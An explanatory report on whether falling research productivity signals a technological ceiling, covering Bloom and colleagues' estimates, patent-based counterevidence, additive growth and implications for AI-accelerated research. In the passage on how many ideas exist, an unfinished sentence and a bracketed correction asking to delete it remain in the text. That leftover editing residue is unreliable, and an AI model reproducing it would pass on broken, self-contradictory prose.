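# Declining research productivity as evidence about an approaching technological ceiling

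## What would a technological ceiling be, and why look for it in research productivity?

A technological ceiling is a level of performance that no further research could exceed. Physicists can calculate the ceiling for some devices, but nobody knows where it lies for technology as a whole, or whether there is one. Economists can measure how much progress research brings, and they have found that each researcher now achieves far less measured progress than researchers did decades ago. We would expect such a decline if technology were nearing a ceiling, but we would also expect it in several other situations, some of which leave room for much more progress.

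### What a ceiling could limit

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which says that unless research effectively ceases, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. A technology counts as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. On this view, funding decisions affect when a capability arrives but not whether it does, because general advances in instruments and understanding eventually make even a neglected technology easy enough to develop with very little effort.

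The conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but so hard to develop that even endless research would never produce it. Or people might continue research forever and never develop some capability that they could have had. Because the conjecture is conditional on continued research, it implies nothing about how far technology will get if research stops early.

Bostrom calls the end state technological maturity, in which capabilities are close to the maximum that anyone could feasibly attain. *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom 2024) describes a world at technological maturity where human nature has become entirely malleable. Present technology is very far from that level.

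Maturity, the ceiling Bostrom has in mind, would be a limit on the full set of attainable capabilities, but a ceiling can be much narrower. It can apply to a single function. An engine, for example, can never turn more than a share 1 − T_cold/T_hot of its heat into work, where T_cold is the temperature of its surroundings and T_hot is the temperature of its heat source, both in kelvin. With surroundings at 300 kelvin and a source at 600, the limit is one half. There could also be a ceiling on an economy's total factor productivity, which is roughly the output it gets from given amounts of labour and capital.

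A ceiling on one function may matter little for the rest of technology. An electric heater turns practically all of its electricity into heat, so no research could make it better at that. Engineers nevertheless found a better way to warm a house, the heat pump, which moves heat in from outdoors and can deliver about three units of heat for each unit of electricity. The ceiling on turning electricity into heat was real, but it didn't limit the productivity of the economy or the range of things people could learn to do.

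A plateau, by contrast, is a period in which performance stops rising for any reason. *Growth and Ideas* (2004), a survey by the growth economist Charles Jones, gives the journey time from New York to San Francisco as an example of progress that stalled for a long while. Physics did not impose that plateau, since Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 until airlines gave it up in 2003.

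Bostrom considered what could make technology as a whole level off not far above where it is now, and found most of the candidates weak. Physical law seems to permit much more than people can do now. Difficulty alone does not explain a permanent plateau if it consists of many feasible steps, because those would only take a long time to complete. The difficulty would have to be of a special kind, such as systems so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build them by trial and error or test them part by part, and it would have to block every route to more advanced technology. The remaining possibility is that people everywhere choose to stop permanently.

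This is a decent argument about the very long run, and Bostrom explicitly sets timescales aside. But if each improvement takes more research than the last, and society will not or cannot keep supplying more, progress could slow to almost nothing with most possible improvements still to be made. So it also matters how much research each improvement takes, and economists have data on this.

### Ideas, productivity and research effort

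Modern growth theory starts from the economist Paul Romer's distinction between objects and ideas. Objects are things such as factories, laptops and hours of work, and ideas are instructions for using them, such as the recipe for turning sand into computer chips. Objects are rival, meaning that one person's use gets in the way of another's, while ideas are nonrival. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2007), a textbook chapter with the same title as the survey, gives the example of a factory in Taiwan where 27 assembly lines follow one laptop design. A twenty-eighth line would need more machines and workers but could use the same design.

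Research has such large effects because ideas are nonrival. In another of Jones's examples, a company spends $800 million to find the formula for an antibiotic, after which each dose costs $10 to make. The formula only has to be found once, and any number of factories can then use it. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not the number of ideas per person.

Nobody can count that stock directly, so economists infer it. Jones's textbook writes an economy's output as

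Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3),

where K is capital, L is labour and A is the stock of ideas. Statisticians have figures for Y, K and L. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the A that makes the equation balance, or in other words the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital leave unexplained. If capital and labour both grow by 10 per cent and output grows by 12 per cent, TFP has risen by about 2 per cent. On figures from Jones, TFP in the US private business sector grew by 1.1 per cent a year from 1990 to 2003 and by 0.6 per cent a year from 2003 to 2022. TFP is the usual stand-in for the level of technology, though as a leftover it also absorbs anything else that affects output, including errors in the statistics.

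The remaining piece is the idea production function, an equation for how fast research improves technology. A simple version is

growth rate of A = research effort × A^(−β).

Economists often measure research effort as research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the number of "effective researchers". Research productivity is the growth rate divided by that effort, so here it equals A^(−β), where the parameter β (beta) sets how steeply productivity falls as the level of technology, A, rises. If β is 0, research productivity stays constant, and a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at a steady percentage forever. If β is 1, every doubling of technology halves research productivity, so society has to double its research effort to keep the same growth rate.

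Older papers, including Jones's survey, count new ideas in absolute amounts and write the exponent on A as φ (phi), which equals 1 − β. Past discoveries help researchers make new ones when φ is above 0, and make new ones harder to find when φ is below 0. Jones compares the second case to a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder.

The case between them, with φ at 0 and β at 1, is easy to misread. Suppose a bricklayer adds a hundred bricks a day to a wall. As the wall grows, each day's work adds a smaller percentage to it, so the bricklayer's "productivity" in the sense of the equation falls every day, even though the bricks are no harder to lay. A fall in research productivity is a fall in proportional improvement, and on its own it does not show whether discoveries are getting harder to make.

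### From less progress per researcher to a ceiling

To get from the decline in research productivity to an approaching ceiling takes an argument along these lines:

1. Each researcher achieves less measured progress than researchers did in the past.
2. The measurements reflect something real: useful discoveries have become harder to make.
3. They have become harder because researchers have already made most of the useful discoveries, and few remain.
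4. Further research will use up the remaining few before long.
5. Technology will therefore soon stop improving.

The conclusion is much stronger than the observation at the start, and there are at least three other ways to read the same decline.

One possible explanation is mismeasurement. TFP is a residual, and Jones concedes that economists do not have great measures of ideas, so progress might be faster than the statistics imply. The benchmark may also be wrong. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors documented the decline, and a comment on their work in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises the question of why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark.

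Another reading is that ideas are unlimited, or practically unlimited, but get harder and harder to find. Jones's textbook illustrates how many there could be by counting the possible 100-word paragraphs that draw on a vocabulary of 20,000 words. There are more than 10^430. If only one in 10^100 contains a useful idea, that still leaves 10^330, compared with about 4 × 10^77 particles in the universe. Romer, whom Jones quotes at the head of the chapter, thought that every generation has underestimated how many ideas remain.

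The obvious weakness of the calculation is that the one in 10^100 is made up. The economist George Akerlof reportedly responded to a similar sum by asking how many of the combinations are like chicken ice cream. I would add that there is a gap between the number of ideas and the quality of the best one, if the report's voice allowed it;

[Correction: please delete the unfinished sentence just above, which begins "I would add". The paragraph continues from here.]

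A ceiling can also exist even when there are many ideas. Engineers could design endless different heat engines, and none would exceed the thermodynamic limit.

Limits on researchers could also explain the decline. According to the burden-of-knowledge hypothesis, people have to learn more and more before they can contribute anything new, so each of them achieves less even if plenty of discoveries remain. AI systems might not share that limit. Bostrom made a similar point about digital minds in 2009, writing that a copy would start with all the original's skills and knowledge and might take minutes or hours to make.

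### Why the difference matters for AI research

As AI systems take over more of the work of research, total research effort could grow far faster than it ever has. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that global research effort is growing at under 5 per cent a year, and that the total cognitive labour of AI is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. They expect this to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, which is possible only if that much progress is left to make.

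A made-up example shows how much a ceiling would matter. Suppose that β is 1, that technology is improving by 1 per cent a year, and that AI systems raise research effort tenfold and hold it there. Technology then doubles in 10 years, instead of the 100 it would have taken at the old level of effort. If there is no ceiling, after another 80 years technology is ten times as advanced as at the start, and growth is back to 1 per cent a year. If there is a ceiling at twice the starting level, and the equation holds right up to it, progress ends after the first 10 years, and the only effect of the extra research effort is to reach the ceiling 90 years sooner.

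A ceiling might also be high enough to allow enormous growth before it is reached. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) studies the feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Ord thinks something will probably stop the explosive growth in models of this loop, and that the true path could be an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens near an upper bound. But the bound could be many orders of magnitude above the starting point.

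If ideas merely become harder to find, the outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty. Bostrom likewise argued in 2009 that an intelligence explosion requires intelligence to grow faster than the difficulty of each further improvement. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is optimistic, suggesting that rising difficulty may be only a minor obstacle once more computing power means more capable researchers. It also leaves open whether AI research is already slowing down because ideas are getting harder to find.

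Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, is more cautious. A desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to compute and which hypothesis to test. Jones calls such tasks weak links and expects them to delay the large gains until machines can do the vast majority of them. An economy held back this way could plateau for years even with many discoveries still to make.

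## How far has research productivity fallen?

By the best-known estimate, a given amount of research in the United States produced one forty-first as much productivity growth in the early 2000s as it had in the 1930s. The estimate comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2017 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. The paper covers the whole US economy, computer chips, crops, medicine and more than a thousand firms, and reports that research productivity fell almost everywhere. The version published in 2020 has slightly different figures for a few cases and the same conclusion.

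### Measuring progress and effort

Bloom and colleagues tested an assumption behind most recent growth models, that a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate (β = 0 in the notation of the last section). Economists find the assumption attractive partly because it implies that a government can permanently raise the growth rate by permanently increasing research.

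Since the assumption is about percentage growth, they count ideas in percentages too, defining a constant flow of ideas as one that produces constant exponential growth. They admit that this definition is just convenient, and that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

They measure research effort in effective researchers, calculated as spending on research and development (R&D) divided by the wages of skilled workers. This is the number of researchers the budget could pay for if it all went on wages. If a laboratory's budget and wages both double, it can hire no more people than before, so its effort hasn't changed. As the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, points out, the measure is not a headcount, because part of any R&D budget goes on equipment and materials.

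### The US economy since the 1930s

For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measure progress by TFP growth in each decade. They measure research effort by taking investment in "intellectual property products" from the national accounts and dividing it by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This investment is mostly R&D but also includes software, books, music and films.

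Between the 1930s and the period from 2000 to 2014, effort rose by a factor of 23 and research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Research productivity is TFP growth divided by effort, so TFP growth must have fallen to 23/41 of its starting rate, or a little over half. Nearly all of the 41-fold decline therefore comes from the rise in effort, and less than a factor of 2 comes from slower TFP growth, which on its own would look like a modest slowdown.

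A 41-fold fall over roughly 70 years means that research productivity halved about every 13 years. To keep growth steady, the country would have had to double its research effort at the same rate. It increased effort by only 4.3 per cent a year, doubling it about every 16 years, and growth slowed.

Research productivity fell by a factor of 8 from the 1960s to the 2000s, though it rose slightly in the 1990s because TFP growth recovered by more than research effort increased.

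Errors in the growth statistics would have to be enormous to explain this fall. If research productivity had stayed constant, a 23-fold increase in effort would have brought a 23-fold increase in growth, from 1.5 per cent a year to about 35 per cent. Bui (2025) summarises the general argument in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a set of slides on the published article: effort in the cases studied typically doubles every 10 to 15 years, so true growth rates would have to double that often too. If statisticians missed one percentage point of growth every year, measured growth would be too low, but the true rate would still be far from doubling every 10 to 15 years.

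The measure of effort is easier to question, because dividing by graduate wages may exaggerate the growth in effort. More people go to college than in the past, so the average graduate may be less able, and graduate wages may have risen more slowly than the pay of someone of constant ability. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) tried two other divisors in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. Research productivity in the whole economy fell by 4.1 per cent a year when they added one percentage point a year to wage growth, and by 4.4 per cent when they used GDP per person, compared with a little over 5 per cent in the main calculation.

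The average ability of researchers may also have fallen as their numbers grew. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an argument by Ekerdt and Wu (2024) that the most able people go into research first. On that account, falling average ability explains around half of the apparent effect of researchers getting in each other's way. This could substantially change how we interpret the decline in research productivity, though most of the decline remains after a correction of the size Bloom and colleagues tried.

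The decline remains even when the count includes researchers in other countries, whose ideas Americans can also use. The number of researchers in OECD countries rose 3.4-fold from 1981, and Bloom and colleagues found that the decline is about as large or larger with broader counts of this kind.

### Why look at single products?

The aggregate figure could still mislead, because it can fall when an economy adds products, even if research on each product is as productive as before. Suppose an economy makes ten products, each with 100 researchers, and every product improves by 2 per cent a year. Later it makes twenty products, with the same number of researchers and the same rate of improvement for each. Total research effort has doubled and growth is unchanged, so research productivity appears to have halved.

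Several economists proposed models of this kind in the late 1990s to defend the assumption of constant research productivity. Bloom and colleagues respond by measuring progress and effort within narrow categories, where a growing number of products can't produce the decline.

But narrow categories have the opposite problem. Research could run into diminishing returns on every product while people keep growth going by inventing new ones, as they did when they moved from steam to electricity and then to semiconductors. Economy-wide research productivity would then stay steady, but it has fallen. Rejecting the assumption therefore requires both kinds of evidence.

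Even then, Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that research productivity in invention could have stayed constant without anyone noticing, if all of the extra research went into improving existing products and none into inventing new ones. They think this unlikely, since it is hard to see why a growing research workforce would never send more people into invention.

### Chips, crops and medicine

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by around 35 per cent a year. Since that rate held roughly steady from 1971 to 2014, research productivity fell by the same factor as research effort rose. Bloom and colleagues added up the R&D of more than 35 companies, using patents to estimate how much of a conglomerate's research concerned semiconductors. They found that a doubling took 18 times as many effective researchers in 2014 as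 in 1971.

The factor of 18 depends on which research is counted and how progress is measured, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size. In the published results that Bui reproduces, other ways of adding up the industry's R&D give factors between 8 and 26, and Intel's R&D alone gives 347. When Bloom and colleagues measured progress by the semiconductor industry's TFP instead of by transistors, they found that research productivity fell by a factor of 5 to 13.

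Crops are a useful check because farming is an old industry with good government records. US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Bloom and colleagues compared growth in yield per acre with two measures of research effort. The narrow measure covers only research on better seeds, and the broad one adds research on protecting crops, for example with pesticides. They preferred yield per acre to yield per farmer because machinery such as tractors strongly affects how much one farmer can produce.

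Research productivity fell most steeply for corn. On the narrow measure, research effort rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009 and research productivity fell 52-fold, so yields were growing less than half as fast at the end of the period as at the start. Soybean research expanded by about as much, but soybean yield growth sped up a little, so research productivity fell 19-fold.

Cotton is the only case Bloom and colleagues summarise in which any measure of research productivity rose. Its yields were growing almost three times as fast at the end of the period as at the beginning, while broad research effort rose only 1.7-fold, so research productivity on that measure increased by 1.3 per cent a year. Narrow effort rose nearly 11-fold, so research productivity fell on that measure.

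In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, the agricultural economists Alston and Pardey (2022) object that Bloom and colleagues compare growth with research done at about the same time. They point out that research adds to a stock of knowledge that can raise yields for many years but also loses value over time. A fixed delay between research and its effect on yields would not matter much if research effort grew steadily, because effort 20 years earlier would have been growing at the same rate. Loss of value is a more serious problem. If many crop researchers work to keep yields from falling as pests adapt, yields could stay level even while those researchers made plenty of useful discoveries.

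In medicine, Bloom and colleagues don't use percentage growth. For drugs they count new molecular entities, which are approved medicines that are not versions of existing ones. The number approved each year shows little trend, while the effective number of researchers rose 9-fold from 1970. By 2007 research productivity had fallen by a factor of 11, but approvals then picked up, and by 2014 the overall decline was only a factor of 5. (A later section takes up why drug discovery became so expensive.)

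This result avoids the bricklayer problem from the last section because each new drug counts as one, however many came before it. Drug companies did get fewer approvals for the same amount of research, although the count treats a minor drug and a blockbuster as equal.

Bloom and colleagues measure progress against cancer and heart disease by the years of life that people gain from lower death rates. Spending figures for each disease are hard to find, so they measure research effort by the number of scientific publications about the disease, or only those that report clinical trials. According to the figures published in Bui, heart disease trials became 24 times as common while research productivity fell 25-fold. Breast cancer trials became 16 times as common while research productivity fell 23-fold.

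For cancer as a whole, research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year if only trials count as research effort, but by 0.6 per cent a year if all publications do. Productivity rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it began to decline. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some fields may get easier to find at first and harder later.

### Listed firms

These case studies might not be typical, so Bloom and colleagues also used Compustat, a database of the accounts of listed companies. They treated growth in a firm's sales, stock market value, employment or sales per worker as a sign of new ideas, and compared averages for successive decades between 1980 and 2015. Among the 469 firms with usable sales figures in three decades, effort rose by a factor of 3.8 and research productivity fell by a factor of 9.2.

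This is the weakest of Bloom and colleagues' measures of progress because a firm can grow when a competitor fails, and young firms often grow fast before settling down, regardless of their research. The main sample also leaves out decades in which a firm shrank. Including those decades, and treating any growth below 1 per cent as 1 per cent, expanded the sample to 986 firms but changed the annual decline in research productivity only from 11.1 to 10.3 per cent.

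Research productivity rose in 22 per cent of the firms tracked for two decades, 12 per cent of those tracked for three and 15 per cent of those tracked for four. Hardly any firms had the roughly constant research productivity that the standard assumption implies.

The published article adds census data on manufacturers, including private companies. The census counts scientists and engineers, so research effort can be measured without choosing a wage. By that measure, research productivity fell by 6 per cent a year, according to Bui.

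### Why chips have the smallest β

The table gives the main estimates from the 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues. The half-life is the time research productivity takes to halve. The medical cases have no β because calculating it requires progress to be measured in percentages.

| Case | β | Half-life in years | Change in research productivity per year | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 3.4 | 13 | −5.3% | 1930–2015 |
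| Moore's law | 0.2 | 10 | −6.8% | 1971–2014 |
| Corn, seeds only | 7.2 | 7 | −9.9% | 1969–2009 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 4.5 | 11 | −6.2% | 1969–2009 |
| Soybeans, seeds only | 6.3 | 9 | −7.3% | 1969–2009 |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | 3.8 | 16 | −4.4% | 1969–2009 |
| Cotton, seeds only | 2.5 | 21 | −3.4% | 1969–2009 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | −0.9 | none (rising) | +1.3% | 1969–2009 |
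| Wheat, seeds only | 6.8 | 11 | −6.1% | 1969–2009 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 3.7 | 21 | −3.3% | 1969–2009 |
| New drugs | – | 20 | −3.5% | 1970–2015 |
| Cancer, all publications | – | 116 | −0.6% | 1975–2006 |
| Breast cancer, trials | – | 7 | −10.1% | 1975–2006 |
| Heart disease, all publications | – | 19 | −3.7% | 1968–2011 |
| Listed firms, by sales | 1.1 | 6 | −11.1% | three decades |

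Research productivity fell faster in semiconductors than in the economy as a whole, and yet semiconductors have by far the smallest positive β. The reason is that the annual decline depends on time, while β depends on how much technology improved. If research productivity is proportional to A^(−β), it falls at β times the growth rate of A, so

β = annual fall in research productivity ÷ annual growth of technology.

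The ratio of the decline in research productivity to the growth rate is about 7/35, or 0.2, for chips. It is more than 3 for the economy, where research productivity is falling at about 5 per cent a year and TFP is growing at roughly 1.5 per cent.

Research productivity in chips took 10 years to halve, while transistor counts doubled five times, a 32-fold increase. In the economy as a whole, research productivity took 13 years to halve, while total factor productivity (TFP) rose by only about 20 per cent.

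The productivity of chip research fell so quickly because companies expanded the research at such a rapid rate. Under the equation, steady growth requires research effort to grow at β times the growth rate of technology. For chips, this meant that research effort had to grow by about 7 per cent a year, and companies were willing to pay for it because so many industries wanted better chips.

The two values of β also imply different changes in how much each researcher contributed in absolute terms. TFP roughly tripled while research productivity in the economy fell 41-fold, so an effective researcher added less than a tenth as much to TFP at the end of the period as at the start. The number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold while research productivity fell 18-fold, so an effective researcher in 2014 added more than 100,000 times as many transistors as one in 1971.

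Some of this contrast comes from the choice of measure. A chip with twice as many transistors is not necessarily twice as useful, and a measure of usefulness that grew more slowly than transistor counts would give a higher β. But β is still only 0.3 in the online appendix's estimates based on the semiconductor industry's TFP.

Progress in chips is a good reason to be careful about inferring a ceiling from the annual decline in research productivity. At the average rate of decline, chip research was already half as productive in 1981 as in 1971, yet transistor counts doubled another 16 times by 2014.

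### Other countries and later data

The same calculation gives a similar result for Germany. *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (Boeing and Hünermund, 2020) applied it to a survey of German firms from 1992 to 2017 and found that research productivity fell by an average of 5.2 per cent a year, halving about every 14 years. The survey includes many small private companies, so the decline isn't limited to American or publicly listed firms.

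Boeing and Hünermund found a much steeper decline in China. Among listed Chinese firms, research productivity fell by almost 24 per cent a year on average between 2001 and 2019, while research effort grew by more than 20 per cent a year. China was moving from investment-based to research-based growth over those years, and they warn against extrapolating from these figures. In the last decade of their data, productivity fell by only 7.3 per cent a year.

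FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, lists this as the study's only replication and classes it as successful. However, the replication follows the original fairly closely and uses the same outcome measures for firms, so it has the same weaknesses. Sales and employment can grow more slowly even if researchers are having as many ideas as before.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that American firms now get more patents from a given amount of R&D, but that their growth has declined after accounting for patenting.

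## Is it discovery that has become harder, or turning discoveries into growth?

Fort and colleagues count individual patents, whereas Bloom and colleagues measure percentage gains, so their results may not conflict. Part of the decline in research productivity comes from this choice of unit, and we can work out roughly how much.

### Percentages or absolute amounts?

Suppose that 1,000 researchers raise a country's TFP by 2 points every year, starting from 100. In the first year, TFP grows by 2 per cent. After 50 years TFP has reached 200, and the same 2 points raise it by only 1 per cent. After 100 years they raise it by 0.67 per cent. Research productivity has fallen by two-thirds, although each researcher adds as many points as before. To get back to 2 per cent growth, the country would now need 3,000 researchers.

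US TFP has roughly tripled since the 1930s, so this effect accounts for a factor of about 3 in the 41-fold decline. The remaining factor of about 14 comes from each effective researcher adding less to TFP.

Bloom and colleagues concede that their evidence is about exponential growth, but they still wrote in the abstract of the published article that "ideas, and the exponential growth they imply, are getting harder to find".

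The economist Brad DeLong thought exponential growth was an odd baseline for measuring research productivity. In *Must-Read*, DeLong (2017) counted 25 doublings of chip density since the early 1970s, which makes chips about 32 million times as dense. An early draft by Bloom and colleagues estimated that research effort had risen by a factor of 25. DeLong saw no reason to be surprised that adding another 32 million units of density takes 25 times as many researchers as adding the first one did. He is right about chips, where each researcher now adds far more transistors than in the early 1970s, but for the economy as a whole, research productivity falls whether growth is measured in percentages or absolute amounts.

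Absolute amounts aren't a natural unit either. TFP comes from GDP statistics, and Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that technology could in principle accelerate enormously without much change in real GDP growth.

Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, thinks that productivity grows by a fixed amount each year rather than a fixed percentage. In *Additive Growth* (2022), he found that total factor productivity (TFP) follows a straight line across countries and periods, except that the size of the yearly increase changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. In one test, he fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to US data from 1947 to 1983 and used each to forecast TFP up to 2019. Actual TFP fell well short of the exponential forecast, which is the slowdown that economists worry about, but it showed no slowdown relative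 to the straight-line forecast.

A later paper supports this for the United States. Jones, Lopez-Salido and Philippon, in *Is Growth Additive?*, started from the assumption that the additive model was unlikely to be right, and the data still favoured it over the exponential one. (This is Callum Jones, not the growth economist Charles Jones.)

Linear and exponential growth are hard to tell apart over a few decades. Starting from 100, growth of 1 per cent a year gives 135 after 30 years, and adding one point a year gives 130. One critique, summarised in the forum thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear*, is that exponential curves do better on long-run data in a fair comparison, and that the straight line does better on recent data mostly because of how the models treat random errors. The breaks in the linear model are also a weakness, because a series of straight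 lines, each steeper than the last, looks much like an exponential curve over a long period.

If Philippon is right, though, economists have been reading too much into falling growth rates. In his additive model, the growth rate converges to zero while living standards keep rising by ever larger amounts, so a falling growth rate doesn't imply a ceiling. But the model doesn't explain why research effort had to rise 23-fold to keep TFP rising each year by an amount not much larger than in the 1930s.

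### More patents for each research dollar

Growth per researcher can fall even if discoveries are as easy to make as ever. Ritter (2026) argues in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* that Bloom and colleagues mainly show that research brings less growth than it used to. The claim that something about the structure of knowledge makes discovery harder is a separate one, about the cause. US GDP per person grew by about 2.5 per cent a year from 1948 to 1973 and by about 1.4 per cent after 2000, but we can't tell from those figures alone which step from research to economic growth got worse.

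Fort and colleagues therefore look at the two steps separately, using patents to measure ideas. They matched US patents to Census Bureau records of all private businesses with employees, from 1977 to 2021. Real R&D spending tripled in these data while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, the pattern Bloom and colleagues found.

The average firm's patents per R&D dollar have risen 50 per cent since 1977, according to Karthik Tadepalli's 2025 essay in the magazine *Asterisk*. Because the ratio varies so much, Tadepalli relies only on the absence of the steep fall that Bloom and colleagues would predict, not on the increase itself.

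A rise in trivial patents could produce the same result, so Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2018) identifies these by comparing the texts of patents over nearly two centuries. A patent scores highly if it differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, and the top scorers count as breakthroughs. They include patents for the telephone, the typewriter and frozen foods. According to Tadepalli, firms now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per R&D dollar as they did in 1977.

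Fort and colleagues also tracked individual firms over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its R&D by 10 per cent typically got 2.6 per cent more patents, and by the 2010s it got 4.8 per cent more. They don't treat this as proof that the R&D caused the patents. But for a hidden factor to explain the increase, its effect would have to have grown for decades.

The second step, from patents to growth, did not weaken either. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster had faster growth in sales per worker, and the link was strongest in the most recent years. Fort and colleagues split sales growth into its sources and found that the growth predicted by firms' own patents stayed fairly steady. The growth that patents don't explain declined, especially after 2002.

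This is good evidence against fishing out, in which past discoveries reduce the absolute flow of new ones. It's much weaker evidence against a positive β, because of the unit problem. If a firm has 1,000 patents and its 100 researchers produce 50 more in a year, its stock grows by 5 per cent. If years later it has 4,000 patents and 100 researchers produce 75 in a year, the stock grows by less than 2 per cent. Patents per researcher have risen by 50 per cent, but research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, has fallen by more than 60 per cent.

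The steady contribution of patents to growth doesn't fit well with the title *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. If R&D tripled and patents continued to predict about the same growth, the growth from patents per R&D dollar fell by around two-thirds. This ratio might not have fallen within each firm, since more firms could be sharing the larger R&D total, just as an economy can spread its research over more products. Fort and colleagues also suggest that some of the unexplained slowdown may come from firms learning less from each other's ideas. That would also be a problem with ideas, even if it didn't show up in any firm's own patents.

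### Do markets reward innovators less?

Tadepalli concludes that researchers are as inventive as ever but that markets have become worse at using new inventions. Suppose plant breeders keep producing better seeds, but farmers don't buy them because they haven't heard of them or think they're too risky. Yields would stagnate, and Bloom and colleagues would record a fall in research productivity.

Stock market evidence suggests that firms are making better technology but earning less from it. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues estimated the value of patents from how a company's share price responds to news about them. Tadepalli reports that Fort and colleagues used this measure and found that the average value of a patent has fallen since the start of their data, even as breakthroughs per dollar increased.

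The proposed mechanism is a decline in allocative efficiency, the extent to which the most productive firms win the most business. Suppose two firms have equal workforces, and one produces 100 units per worker and the other 200, for an average of 150. If both become 10 per cent more productive but the less productive firm's share of the workers rises to 60 per cent, the average rises only to 154, an increase of less than 3 per cent.

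Something like this has happened in the United States, according to Tadepalli's account of work by the economist Ryan Decker and co-authors. They found that the average firm's productivity grew as fast as before, but less productive firms gained market share. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates compared possible causes of the related decline in business dynamism, including taxes, R&D subsidies and the cost of starting a firm. They attributed almost all of the decline to lagging firms failing to catch up with the leaders. Nobody has established why this happens, though Tadepalli mentions market power, regulation and poor financing as possible reasons.

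Markets probably explain part of the slowdown, but they can't explain all of the fall in research productivity. Weak competition might stop the best chip company from winning customers, but it wouldn't obviously multiply the research needed to fit twice as many transistors on a chip. The timing is also a problem, because research productivity in the US economy had already fallen about fivefold between the 1930s and the 1960s, before Fort and colleagues' data begin.

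Value per patent may also have fallen because firms split their inventions across more patents. If firms started to file two patents for an invention they would once have covered with one, patents per R&D dollar would double and the value of each would halve, even if nothing had changed in laboratories or markets.

### Could patents be the problem?

Most patents score poorly on both later citations and stock market value, according to IESE's *Many of the patents companies file are useless* (2026). Fort and colleagues reply that the link between patents and growth didn't weaken, as it should have if patents had become less meaningful.

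That reply works if some firms pad their patents more than others, but not if all firms pad equally, because the firms with the most real inventions would still have the fastest growth in patents. The regression would then overstate the growth that comes from patents and understate the growth from everything else by the same amount. If padding became more common over time, the result would look just like a decline in the growth from everything else.

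Counts of breakthrough patents are a better defence, since filing more patents doesn't make later inventors write similar ones. But manufacturers' share of breakthroughs fell from 73 to 12 per cent between the 1970s and the 2010s, while the share from firms in information, management and professional services reached 66 per cent. The rise in breakthroughs may therefore be due in large part to the opening of one enormous field, digital technology, and may be weak evidence about research in older fields.

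Earlier patent data showed the opposite. In the 1980s and 1990s, economists including Samuel Kortum found that patents per researcher were falling, which helped inspire the first models in which ideas get harder to find. Measuring research in dollars instead of researchers doesn't explain the conflict. Skilled wages have risen faster than prices, so patents per researcher should have grown even more than patents per dollar.

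The period may explain some of it, since much of the older evidence comes from before 1977 and the ratio could have fallen first and risen later.

The result also depends on which firms are counted. Fort and colleagues find the same fall in patents per dollar when they look only at listed companies, although citations and breakthroughs per dollar rose even there. Averaging across firms can also hide a fall in the overall ratio. For example, a large company might get 500 patents from 1,000 units of R&D, while nine small firms each get 10 patents from 10 units. If the large company later doubles its R&D and gets 600 patents, while each small firm gets 16 from the same 10 units, the average firm's ratio rises from 0.95 to 1.47, but the ratio for all the firms together falls from 0.54 to 0.36.

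Patent law also changed. In 1982 Congress created a specialised court for patent appeals, and in 1998 that court confirmed that firms could patent business methods. Fort and colleagues allow for changes common to all firms when they estimate how patents respond to R&D, but a plain count of patents per dollar does not adjust for them.

### The dispute over disruptive science

Citations seemed to offer separate evidence of a slowdown. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and reported in *Nature* that both had become much less disruptive. Average disruption scores fell by around 90 per cent across various disciplines, as Curry and Waltman (2026) recount in *Disruption eruption*.

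The scores come from the CD index, which rests on the idea that a disruptive paper makes earlier work irrelevant. For any paper, count the later papers that cite it but none of its references (F), those that cite both (B), and those that cite only its references (R). Then

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

If six later papers cite only the paper, two cite both the paper and its references, and two cite only the references, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. Scores range from −1 to 1.

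A paper with no recorded references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because B and R must be zero. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that such entries drove the trend. A bug in plotting software had hidden about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of 1 from the original charts, though they still counted towards the averages. Most had no recorded references. In a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents without recorded references, 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did contain references that the databases had missed.

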